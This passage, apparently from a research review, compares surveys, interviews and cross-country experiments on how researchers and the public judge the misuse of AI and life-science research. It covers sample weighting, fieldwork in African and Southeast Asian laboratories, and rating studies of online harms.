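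Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble the people from the same region who did not. The 26 respondents from Asia and the Pacific may be unusually well connected to American colleagues, in which case giving them more weight would magnify the error. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) urge caution about claims that a sample is properly weighted, because some questions may intimidate marginalised groups and keep them from taking part. They cite British health surveys that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% in one set of results and 6% in another, with no such discrepancy for the white majority.

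Weighting cannot correct for the missing regions in Kaffee and colleagues' survey, which had only three respondents in Asia and one in Africa. Even if all three respondents in Asia called dual use important, the true share among researchers there could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% level of confidence. With a share of 37%, three researchers picked at random would all call it important about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). If the one respondent in Africa also called it important, the true share there could be as low as 5%. These bounds assume random selection, but the four respondents were not picked at random, so the true shares could be even lower.

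If the team weighted its three respondents in Asia up to 26% of the total, each would account for almost nine percentage points of every result, more than four times as much as before. A team needs about 100 respondents from a region to estimate opinion there to within ten percentage points, and about as many from each of two regions to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference between them.

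### Researchers and the people at risk

A survey that matched the ACL's membership exactly would represent the people who do the research, but not the people who would suffer from its misuse. Misuse of the Tibetan dialect model would harm the people who speak Tibetan, and a sample with the correct number of Chinese computer scientists could easily include no Tibetan speakers. The Chinese scientists probably know more about the Chinese police than Californians do, but some may work for the companies that supply the police.

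Researchers are the right people to ask how often researchers think about misuse, and for that question the main problem with Kaffee and colleagues' survey is that it had too few respondents. But the team also used the answers to choose the harms on its checklist. The people exposed to those harms have at least as good a claim as researchers to judge which ones matter.

Crime, which Kaffee and colleagues left off the checklist, is an example. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how AI could harm people's lives, researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey by the Office for National Statistics. Loth and colleagues' experts rated faked audio the most threatening kind of fake in finance, by a small margin, and repeatedly brought up fraud with cloned voices.

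The agreement between researchers and the public is weaker evidence than it appears, because O'Donovan and colleagues took their list of harms from a survey written for Britain and had only British figures for comparison. People in Lagos or Manila might have wanted a different list. Tahaei and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed 44 papers on public surveys about AI. In 38 of them, the researchers had not sought feedback from participants while designing the questions, and 11 had no author from the countries they studied.

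The London team also asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common category, with 10.6% of answers. But the team defined it as deliberate harm by "members of the public or criminals", and its published list has no category for government surveillance. A researcher's fear of the police might therefore fall under privacy, concentration of power, or malicious use. This makes the result a poor guide to concern about government surveillance, the misuse that Tibetan speakers would have most reason to fear.

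For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading publication venues in the autumn of 2023. Of those asked about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% thought the scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might choose "extreme" because the scenario is disastrous or because it is likely. Respondents in two regions could therefore give the same answer for different reasons.

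Researchers may also be reluctant to involve the affected population early. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the London survey, reports that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which would be too late to affect a team's choice of project.

### Whether the answers differ between countries

If researchers everywhere gave the same answers, the missing countries would cost little. On misuse, the published results are thin:

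| Survey | Closest question to dual use | Result | Comparison between places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues | How important is dual use to your research? | 77% somewhat or very important | None, and too few respondents for one |
| van Miltenburg | What negative effects of the technology do you know of? | A list of harms, without counts | Impossible |
| Michael and colleagues | Is it unethical to release a system that is easy to use harmfully? | 59% agree | The paper discusses gender, not region |
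| O'Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 10.6% malicious use | None by country for this question |
| Loth and colleagues | Which risks from generative AI are most urgent? | 78% election interference by faked video | None, and too few respondents for one |

In the Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions, which gives indirect evidence about regional differences. Working in the United States appears twice, both times for questions about whether models understand language. No region appears for the misuse question, so any regional correlation there is at most about 0.19.

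There could still be a difference that matters. On the same question, 74% of women and 53% of men agreed, and that 21-point gap did not make the top ten either. Because only 26 respondents were from Asia and the Pacific, even a 30-point gap for that group could have stayed off the list.

The closest thing to a regional comparison of views on dual use is a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 authors from two leading conferences, and 524 responded. The survey covered whether other researchers should work on three military uses of AI. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

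Zhang and colleagues call these results "broadly consistent" across groups, including groups defined by where people took their first degree. The consistency they describe is mainly in the order, with weapons the least acceptable and logistics the most. Groups that share this order can still differ in how strongly they object to surveillance. The question also concerned work in the country where the respondent now lived, so a Chinese graduate working in Boston was giving a view on surveillance research in the United States. Her answer is weak evidence of how she would regard the same research in China.

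Trust varied more. Respondents with a first degree from the United States trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and Chinese technology companies significantly less than those with a first degree from China did. Respondents with Chinese degrees also trusted Western companies more than those with American degrees did, and they distinguished less between Western and Chinese firms. This is probably the most important regional result in any of these surveys for dual-use assessment, because a reviewer's trust in a government affects whether she counts its use of a tool as misuse.

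Most of the Chinese graduates who answered had left China. So few respondents did their research there that Zhang and colleagues dropped their ratings of the American and Chinese militaries from the main results. The survey barely reached the researchers whose views of the Chinese state would be most informative. Those living in China might trust the state more than emigrants do, or they might trust it less but hesitate to tell a foreign university.

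On other subjects, the evidence is mixed on whether researchers' views differ by geography. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. By contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest on any major issue.

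Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers what counts as intelligence and found no significant difference by region of origin or work. But most respondents worked in north-western Europe and North America, so the test could have missed quite large differences. The team advises others to recruit through channels outside the West.

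Researchers in different places disagree about some things and agree about others. Views on language models differed between the United States and Europe, which are usually grouped together as "Western", but researchers who had studied in different regions ranked military uses in the same order. These results don't show whether views on dual use differ by region, so it would be a mistake to assume that they do.

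Someone could compare the London data by country without running a new survey. The data include about 300 researchers in China and probably more than 100 in India, enough for a fair comparison with the United States and Europe. O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether people's greatest worries varied with gender, employer and three attitudes to AI, but they did not test country. If most of the 300 in China answered the open question, it would be clear if they worried about malicious use at half or double the overall rate of 10.6%. The comparison would still cover only people who publish in English and were willing to answer in it, and the team would have to re-read the answers to separate fear of criminals from fear of the state.

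## Interviews and fieldwork with scientists in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe

Interviews can reveal what researchers in China have in mind when they worry about malicious use, whereas a questionnaire usually shows only how many of them worry. The most direct interviews on dual use took place in the life sciences. Biologists use the term "dual-use research of concern" for research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm, such as work that makes a virus spread more easily. Since 2001, scientific academies and research funders, mostly Western, have promoted courses on the subject, and foreign organisations run much of the ethics teaching that scientists in poorer countries receive.

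If scientists in Kampala react to such a course differently from scientists in Edinburgh, they may hold different values, but they may also lack the money and staff to put the course into practice, face more pressing dangers, or be new to the subject. Only a difference in values would mean that the two groups judge the same harm differently.

### Four African laboratories

Louise Bezuidenhout, a laboratory scientist who had moved into sociology, wanted to know whether researchers in developing countries could engage with these courses. In 2011 and 2012 she visited two laboratories in South Africa, one in Uganda and one in Kenya. She held at least ten interviews and one focus group at each site and spent a lot of time watching people run experiments (*Ethics in the Minutiae*, Bezuidenhout, 2015). Her interviewees ranged from students and technicians to institute directors.

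Her chapter in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), describes what they told her. Most had problems with the way the courses presented dual use, which was mainly as a matter of bioterrorism. Many found the topic interesting but thought it belonged to America and Britain, where the threat was real. At least a fifth were hostile. One interviewee, who had never considered the issue before, called it "totally irrelevant and paranoid" and objected to the huge sums spent fighting a "phantom threat" while colleagues were trying to do research in the middle of an HIV and tuberculosis epidemic.

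Other interviewees adapted the idea to their own circumstances by replacing the terrorist in the usual definition with an irresponsible journalist who uses scientific findings to spread fear. Bezuidenhout does not say how many did this. Those who did were then willing to think critically about their own daily work, which talk of bioterrorism had not prompted them to do.

Kaffee and colleagues' definition would cover a journalist who deliberately distorted a finding to frighten people, but not one who was careless. The nearest item on their checklist is C5, on manipulation and disinformation, but a reviewer in London would probably not think of the press when answering it.

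### Duties that scientists could not carry out

Many interviewees also said they could do nothing about dual use even if it was a problem. The courses drew on a list of duties that the ethicist Frida Kuhlau and her colleagues had proposed in 2008. Under this list, scientists should help prevent and respond to bioterrorism, consider the negative implications of their work, withhold sensitive information, limit access to dangerous materials and report suspicious activity. Teachers usually present these duties as applying to every laboratory in the world.

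Bezuidenhout argues that most dual-use measures assume services that Western laboratories take for granted. Scientists can report a concern only if there is an office to receive it. In all four laboratories she studied, people asked her whom they should report to, and often there was no answer. One laboratory received no core funding from its government, so foreign grants paid for its research and running costs. Scientists there were unwilling to report anything because "misunderstandings might shut us down entirely". The grants were for specific projects and did not cover building maintenance or improvements, so there was no money for better security.

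Customs was another obstacle. One interviewee said deliveries already took four to six weeks and any new restriction would make this worse. In two of the laboratories, at least five people told Bezuidenhout stories about scientists who had evaded customs to move samples. The storytellers agreed that this was wrong but sympathised, because they thought the research mattered more than an obtuse bureaucracy. Stricter export controls on biological samples could therefore encourage more people to evade them.

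Kuhlau and her colleagues attach conditions to the duties they propose, including that a duty must lie within a scientist's professional capacity and ability. Bezuidenhout argues that the conditions mainly separate students from senior researchers and make no allowance for poorly supported laboratories. The wording looks broad enough to cover such laboratories, and might excuse a scientist who has nobody to report to, but a scientist who learns the duties in a course as a list of obligations would not know that.

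*Moving life science ethics debates beyond national borders* (Bezuidenhout, 2013) argues that African scientists interpreted the principles behind dual use differently, and that this shows the limits of a single global system of ethics for the life sciences. Bezuidenhout's doctoral thesis, *Contextuality in Life Science Ethics* (2013), compared scientists in sub-Saharan Africa and the UK and reports significant variations in how the two groups engaged with the topic.

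The interviews support the point about working conditions much better than the point about principles. The person who spoke of a phantom threat was disputing how likely an attack was, and nobody Bezuidenhout quotes in her chapter suggests that a deliberate epidemic would be tolerable. Someone who valued lives exactly as a British scientist does, but saw far more people dying of HIV, would probably also put HIV research first. The worry about journalists is the most likely to reflect a real difference in values, but scientists whose laboratory could close because of a misunderstanding also have a practical reason to fear a scare story.

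Bezuidenhout also visited British laboratories, but neither her chapter nor *Ethics in the Minutiae* reports what people there said, so a reader of these two works cannot tell how many British biologists would also have called bioterrorism irrelevant to their work.

### What teaching can show

Kaffee and colleagues state that views of dual use vary by place, citing a 2012 article by James Revill and others about teaching the subject in Austria, Italy, Pakistan and Sweden. Teaching experience is useful for designing courses, but it is an indirect way to compare judgements of harm. A class in Pakistan may react differently from one in Sweden because of the teacher, the timetable or what the students already knew.

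Giulio Mancini, a colleague of Revill's, used questionnaires in Pakistan and Morocco to find out what students knew and what teaching already existed. His thesis, *Education and Security* (Mancini, 2016), gives several examples of students learning what a course set out to teach. But he had little evidence on whether courses that made students familiar with dual use also changed anyone's behaviour or reduced the risk of deliberate disease.

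### Five countries in Southeast Asia

*DURC Landscape in Southeast Asia* (Caballero-Anthony, Montesclaros and colleagues, 2025) combines interviews with a study of laws and policies. From March to September 2024, a team in Singapore interviewed 32 specialists who worked in health, security, universities and laboratory management in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Because the team chose them for their knowledge of biosecurity, biosafety and biotechnology, much of what they said about awareness describes other scientists. The last column below comes from expert opinions that the team had collected for an earlier report.

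| | Rules on dual-use research | List of dangerous agents | Safety committees in institutions | National oversight agency | Perceived risk from dual-use research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Guidelines | Draft | Voluntary | No | High |
| Malaysia | Guidelines | Draft | Voluntary | No | Low |
| Philippines | Guidelines | Draft | Voluntary | No | Moderate |
| Thailand | Law, dual use implied | Yes | Mandatory | Yes | Less significant |
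| Singapore | Law, dual use explicit | Yes | Mandatory | Yes | Low |

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have the same entries for rules and institutions, yet the experts rated the risk as high in one, low in another and moderate in the third. Singapore has the same low rating as Malaysia but very different rules. Caballero-Anthony and colleagues note that a low rating can mean that a country already has systems to control a risk. That may well explain Singapore's rating, but it is a poor explanation for Malaysia's, because only about 30% of public universities there have a safety committee and a review can take months.

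These ratings are too weak to show national attitudes. If about as many experts took part as in the 2024 interviews, each rating reflects the views of about six people. The experts may also have understood the question differently. Caballero-Anthony and colleagues use "dual-use research of concern" to cover laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and the Indonesian experts who rated such research a high risk rated bioterrorism a low risk.

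Official statements are no more reliable as a guide. Indonesia's entry in a United Nations database cites two articles of its health law as oversight of dual-use research, although the team found that the country has no national legislation on the subject. All five countries have ratified the treaty banning biological weapons, but only Indonesia explicitly mentioned dual-use research in its statement to the treaty's 2023 meeting, and only Thailand did at the 2022 review conference.

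Interviewees gave mostly bureaucratic reasons for weak rules. Indonesia has drafted a list of dangerous agents, but its ministries disagree about which ministry should publish it. Malaysia's list is part of a bill that conflicting interests have held up since 2015. Filipino laboratory specialists said their Congress knew little about biosecurity and did not treat a law on it as a priority. These reasons do not suggest that Malaysians or Filipinos would be less troubled by an engineered virus than Singaporeans would.

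Caballero-Anthony and colleagues think that Singapore's history may explain its stricter regime. The country had a Nipah virus outbreak in 1999, anthrax hoaxes in 2001 and SARS in 2003. But the same Nipah outbreak was far larger in Malaysia, which still has no comparable law. Experience of disease can give a government a reason to act, but its ministries also have to be able to agree on a bill.

Competing priorities better explain the region's limited interest in dual use. Experts in all five countries, including wealthy Singapore, put new and returning infectious diseases in the highest category of risk. The African scientist who wanted to get on with HIV research had made a similar choice, so worrying more about natural disease than about misuse is not peculiar to Africa or to poor countries.

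The interviews in Singapore are also evidence against explaining low awareness by a lack of money or law. Singapore has explicit legislation, mandatory committees and well-funded laboratories, yet the specialists said its life scientists had limited awareness of how to recognise dual-use research in their own projects. They said the same of scientists in Thailand. One specialist described a huge gap between awareness of biosafety, which scientists practise every day, and awareness of biosecurity, which many of them hardly know.

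### Latin American journals and index scores

The evidence from Latin America comes from documents. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions across the region pay too little attention to misuse. It cites a 2014 study of 216 life-science journals from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. None had a written policy on dual use, although many gave authors guidance on plagiarism or the treatment of animals.

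The 2021 Global Health Security Index scores countries on their oversight of dual-use research and their culture of responsible science. Mexico and Argentina scored 0, Brazil and the United Kingdom 33.3, and the United States and Canada 50. Because the United Kingdom scored the same as Brazil, it is hard to treat the scores as a measure of Latin American culture. Critics of the index say it relies too heavily on public documents and so favours rich countries.

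Flores-Coronado and colleagues suggest several reasons why Latin America appears to lack policies on misuse. Editors may not regard misuse as urgent, federal and provincial rules may conflict, officials may concentrate on keeping pathogens inside laboratories, and funding comes in short bursts. They acknowledge that little research has examined these causes. Their article gives good reason to think the region lacks policies, but has no evidence on how Latin American scientists would judge a particular misuse.

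The missing journal policies may also have made little difference. Thirty-two science journals agreed in 2003 on guidelines for changing or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. Bezuidenhout and Rappert (2012), in *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences*, report that no journal appeared to have rejected a paper on security grounds since then. They also knew of no funder that had turned down a proposal for that reason, although several funders had added questions about dual use to their application forms.

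### Low awareness in rich countries

Bezuidenhout and Rappert found that practising life scientists in general gave little thought to the destructive potential of their work, though attention varied from place to place. Low awareness outside the West may therefore not reflect a cultural difference. Bezuidenhout and Rappert also describe a 2011 report by the US National Research Council, which found limited teaching on dual use. In most countries, a course existed only because a committed individual or a particular project had started one.

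Researchers at the American drug company whose software designed nerve agents had spent decades using computers to improve health. They had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, yet they wrote of misuse that "the thought had never struck us". The African interviewee who called the idea of dual use paranoid had also never considered it before.

Once aware of possible misuse, the American researchers restricted access to details of their model, while the African scientist still thought the subject irrelevant. Low awareness can explain why neither had thought about misuse before, but not why the African scientist dismissed it after hearing about it. Their experiences were hardly comparable, though, because the Americans had watched their own software produce thousands of probable poisons, whereas the African scientist had heard about a general threat from terrorists.

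Swiss scientists were wary of outside rules too. The Swiss Academy of Sciences held discussions with more than 40 representatives of most of the country's academic life-science institutions. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports that participants considered a formal code of conduct too restrictive but welcomed efforts to raise awareness and educate scientists, which suggests they thought their colleagues knew too little. The academy produced a brochure instead of a code. An observer might have attributed the same result in Nairobi to African attitudes towards Western regulation.

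More training would probably help, but there is little evidence of its effect. Flores-Coronado and colleagues describe iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. In 2021, 15 teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects. One of these teams had attended the competition's workshop on the subject, three had attended similar workshops run by local associations, and the other 11 had apparently attended neither. Measuring the workshops' effect would also require knowing how many teams attended one and still overlooked a risk.

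A scientist can also know a great deal about bioterrorism and consider it unlikely. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the London researchers Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) drew on years of taking part in British and international meetings on synthetic biology and biological weapons. They concluded that fears about the misuse of synthetic biology were exaggerated and, more importantly, misplaced. The African interviewee's remark about a phantom threat is a blunter version of an opinion that some British specialists held. A survey that counted everyone with low concern as unaware would misclassify them all.

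### What carries over to AI

Marris and colleagues doubted the threat mainly because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others in a laboratory and cannot get from a published paper. The need for such skill gives much less protection against the misuse of released software. A police force that wanted a dialect classifier could download Voxlect's and run it on ordinary computers without building its own. Customs delays and the cost of secure buildings, both prominent in Bezuidenhout's interviews, also matter far less for software. Unlike a biologist, who can lock samples in a freezer, an AI researcher cannot recall a model that strangers have already copied, so she has to decide how to handle the risk of misuse before releasing it.

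The finding that duties depend on institutions applies fully to AI. The answers to the last three questions on Kaffee and colleagues' checklist depend largely on what a researcher's institution provides. Suppose a researcher in Kampala and another in Edinburgh release the same dialect model and agree about its dangers. If only the university in Edinburgh offers training and has a board that reviews software, the researcher in Kampala will have to answer no to C7 and C8. Someone comparing the two forms might conclude that she took misuse less seriously.

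AI researchers may also keep quiet about a possible misuse if their salaries depend on a single foreign grant and the funder might react by ending the project. Interviewers should therefore ask researchers both whether they have concerns and what would happen to someone who raised one.

Bezuidenhout's result that dual use is not a problem for Africa should not be carried over to AI research. Her interviewees were rejecting a threat from terrorists with pathogens, which seemed remote to them. Telephone fraud and police surveillance, which require no laboratory, may seem much closer. A scientist in Nairobi who is unconcerned about anthrax might be very worried about cloned voices. Some of the African scientists became willing to discuss misuse only after they had replaced the terrorist with a misuser they recognised, so interviewers in AI have good reason to ask people whom they fear before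 presenting a list of possible misusers.

Sambasivan and colleagues used 36 interviews in their work on India, which shows that this kind of research is possible in AI. They studied fairness, however, and a system can treat people unfairly without anyone misusing it.

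## Experiments and polls that put the same question to people in many countries

Interviewers can ask scientists why they dismiss a danger, but they rarely put exactly the same case to people in several countries. Other researchers have done this with the public, mostly by recruiting internet users to rate social media posts or uses of AI. They reached far more people outside the West than the surveys of AI researchers, which relied on publication records and professional networks. But they asked participants to judge posts and working systems, not research that someone might misuse.

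### Online harms

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. A Facebook grant funded the survey. Participants imagined seeing a harmful post, such as one calling people from a certain country insects. They then typed how much they would fine its author and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The team averaged the two amounts to get a severity score. Each participant judged half of the 66 kinds of content in the survey.

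On a five-point scale, Americans rated images of child exploitation 1.9 times as upsetting as clickbait. When they could type any amount of money instead, they rated the images almost 15 times as severe. A reviewer who wants to multiply severity by likelihood needs ratios of this second kind, which a five-point scale cannot provide.

The eight countries agreed most about which content was worst and which was mildest. Clickbait came last or second to last everywhere, and every country put at least one harm to vulnerable groups, such as children, in its top six. The countries disagreed more about the middle of the list. They disagreed most overall about the sale of marijuana. The highest and lowest rankings for depictions of self-injury were 45 places apart, as were those for the sexualisation of minors.

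Jiang and colleagues conclude that there was much more disagreement than agreement, but their figures also support a milder reading. The correlation between two countries' rankings (1 if the order is identical, 0 if unrelated) ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country, so a kind ranked near the middle could move many places by chance. Ranks also exaggerate differences in severity. On the curve the team fitted to the Indian answers, severity rises by about 1.5% per place, so a gap of 45 places only doubles it (e^(0.015 × 45) ≈ 2.0). On the American curve, the same gap multiplies severity by 3.7.

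The most useful result for dual-use assessment concerns financial harm, a category in which the team included fraud and violations of privacy. Its median rank was between 15 and 22 in all eight countries, which put it in the top third in each. Kaffee and colleagues' checklist omits crime, but it seems a reviewer could add at least fraud without favouring one country's concerns.

Whether people in different countries agree on the worst harm can depend on which other harms they are asked about. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023) describes a study in which people in every country rated sharing sexual photos without consent as the most harmful form of harassment. People outside the United States rated insults as more harmful than Americans did, especially insults that damaged a family's reputation. Jiang and colleagues used a much longer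 list of harms, which included terrorism and the sale of human organs. Americans and Brazilians ranked non-consensual intimate images lower on that list than people in the other countries did, and Egyptians ranked them higher.

### Offensive language

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The team grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

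Comments that mentioned people's religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. The team measured this by calculating the spread (standard deviation) of the regions' majority verdicts on each comment. It averaged 0.47 for comments about social groups and 0.41 for randomly selected ones, even though the random comments came from a pool that earlier raters had already disagreed about. Reviewers in different places will therefore probably give different answers to the fourth question on Kaffee and colleagues' checklist, about harm to marginalised groups.

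Davani and colleagues warn against turning such differences into policy. If people in one region are less likely to call a comment offensive, moderators should not necessarily be more lenient there, because the people whom the comment insults may be a small part of that region's sample.

A smaller experiment covered only countries where English is an official or main language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,061 people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each of 1,580 posts as hate or not, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United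 Kingdom.

Two members of the team then read 400 of the posts on which raters from different countries had disagreed and recorded the likely reason for each disagreement. The most common was sarcasm, followed by raters' own opinions on divisive subjects. Some posts required local knowledge, such as one that mentioned the repeal of "377A" without explaining that this was Singapore's law against sex between men. A rater in Leeds who had never heard of the law might label that post differently from someone in Singapore with the same values.

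### Uses of AI

Surveillance is a more typical concern of dual-use assessment than rude comments are. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about facial recognition. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*, 67% of respondents in China accepted the technology, compared with 47% in the United States and 38% in Germany. The United Kingdom fell between China and Germany.

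People who accept facial recognition may have different things in mind. Kostka and colleagues found that respondents in all four countries associated it more with convenience and security than with surveillance, so some may have been thinking of unlocking a phone. Many Chinese people also seem to accept the technology but still want to be able to refuse it. In a survey of 6,100 Chinese citizens that Kostka and colleagues cite, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of older methods of identification.

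In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), participants in China, Europe and the United States separately rated three kinds of traffic surveillance: conventional, AI-powered, and AI-powered with public shaming of offenders. People in all three places considered public shaming the riskiest and least acceptable. They were equally accepting of conventional surveillance, but Chinese participants were more accepting of both AI versions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among machine-learning researchers, who ranked military uses in the same order wherever they had studied.

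One reason for such gaps is that people in different countries picture different governments. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports on focus groups in the United Kingdom, Australia and China. Participants in all three countries seemed confident that their own government would use facial recognition responsibly, but they worried about countries whose governments they trusted less. An Australian gave China as the example. If a pollster asks people in Sydney and Beijing whether "the government" should have the technology, each group will judge its own government. A reviewer who wants to know how people regard Chinese police surveillance has to name the Chinese police in the question.

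Recent polls also suggest that Western countries don't share a single view of AI. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) asked people in seven countries for their opinions of AI for emotional support. The British and Americans were the most favourable, mainland Europeans were less so, and the Dutch were the least favourable. A panel of Californians might therefore represent Dutch opinion poorly. China again stands out in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where people in most countries tended to see AI as an opportunity, the Chinese most strongly.

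*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether any aspect of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, though only 56 people took part in Cameroon. In the United Arab Emirates, 42% said yes. In most countries, between a fifth and a third of respondents were not sure.

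Respondents in every country mentioned religion and tradition when they explained what they wanted to exclude. Other answers were more local, such as slavery in the United States, Hitler in Germany, and prayers in Nigeria. Respondents also chose the three identities that mattered most to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition was in the top three in 12 of the 13 countries and missed it by one percentage point in South Korea. Respondents across countries agreed on which subject is sensitive, but a tool that generates sacred images could still offend people in one country and please people in another.

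In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The models' ranking changed with the raters' location. One model rose seven places when only ratings from Africa were counted, and another fell seven when only ratings from Asia were. But participants chose their own topics, so people in different regions were partly rating different conversations.

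| | Countries and people | What people judged | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 8 countries, 1,696 people | 66 kinds of harmful content | Rankings correlate at 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Davani and colleagues | 21 countries, 4,309 people | Whether comments are offensive | Spread across regions of 0.47 for comments about social groups |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 countries, 1,061 people | Whether posts are hate speech | Pairs of countries agree on 74% to 84% of posts |
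| Kostka and colleagues | 4 countries, 6,633 people | Facial recognition | 38% to 67% accept it |
| van Liemt and colleagues | 13 countries, 5,629 people | Whether AI should never depict part of their culture | 23% to 43% say yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Born in 75 countries, 1,500 people | Replies from 21 language models | Models move by up to seven places |

### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

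Two countries can have different averages while most people in each disagree with their neighbours. The usual way to compare the two kinds of disagreement is to split the variance of the ratings, a measure of how far they spread around their average:

country's share = between-country variance ÷ total variance.

The between-country variance measures how far the countries' averages lie from one another, and the within-country variance measures how far people lie from their own country's average. The two add up to the total variance. Suppose people rate a use of AI on a scale, and the variance is 0.3 between countries and 2.7 within them. Country then accounts for 0.3 ÷ 3.0, or 10%, of the total variance.

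Given those numbers, nationality only weakly predicts a person's opinion. Suppose one country's mean rating is average and another's is one standard deviation higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the second country will give a higher rating than a random person from the first about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), crowd workers from 50 countries gave 18,125 ratings of how toxic comments were. The differences between countries were statistically highly significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance, but individual raters differed more than countries did.

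Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people in the same region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 with people in other regions. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa had the most distinctive shared view of any region, but their agreement was still only 0.14 among themselves, compared with 0.10 with outsiders. The team also grouped people by their answers to a moral values questionnaire. One of these groups was more cohesive than any region, but others were less cohesive than randomly chosen raters, so grouping people by values was not reliably better than grouping them by region.

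In the hate-speech experiment, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from each post's raters, ignoring nationality. These panels agreed on about 81% of posts, so two panels will disagree on roughly 19% wherever their members live. Panels from two different countries disagreed on 21.2%. The country effect is somewhat larger than this two-point difference suggests, because the random panels also included people from different countries. Panels from Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts, clearly more than chance would explain.

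Country also explains only about 6% of the variance in yes-or-no answers on accepting facial recognition when China, the United States and Germany are counted equally (about 0.015 of a total variance of 0.25). A Pew survey cited by Kostka and colleagues found that about 60% of white Americans trusted law enforcement with facial recognition, compared with 43% of Black Americans. The question was different, but that gap is nearly as wide as the 20-point difference in acceptance between China and the United States.

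Country explains only 6% of the variance in individual opinion on facial recognition, but that is enough that a vote on it would pass in China and fail in Germany. An assessor choosing a panel should therefore include more than one country, with enough people from each to cover the groups within it that are likely to disagree.

When only a few people per country are asked, the country averages can differ mostly by chance. If the within-country variance is 2.7, as in the invented example, the averages of three-person panels will have a variance of 0.9 from chance alone (2.7 ÷ 3), three times the real variance between countries. With 100 people per country, chance adds only 0.027. A conference that invited three reviewers from each of eight regions could easily mistake their personal differences for regional ones.

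Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the top ten models could change depending on which 100 people were randomly sampled. In the United States, the most popular model was the first choice of at most 45% of the people who saw it next to three others. Choosing a model by asking 100 white Americans gave good results for the average American but worse results for those who were not white. A reviewer who consulted only a country's majority could likewise get worse results for its minorities without noticing, because the national average would look fine.

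### What can produce a false difference

Translation may explain some of the differences between countries. Jiang and colleagues paid professional translators, but their categories came from the English-language rules of social media companies. They acknowledge that people elsewhere may not recognise some of these harms and may suffer others that the list omits. Davani and colleagues avoided translation by using English throughout, which excluded everyone who was not fluent.

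Even then, people used the answer options differently. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. The comments were in English, so Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood them less well than people in Africa did. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some of the ratings from sub-Saharan Africa are guesses.

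People also use scales differently. Some choose the highest number for anything they dislike, while others reserve it for acts as serious as murder. Jiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's fines so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. This removed the effects of currency and temperament, but also any difference in overall level. If everyone in Egypt thought every harm was twice as bad as Americans did, the rescaled numbers would look the same.

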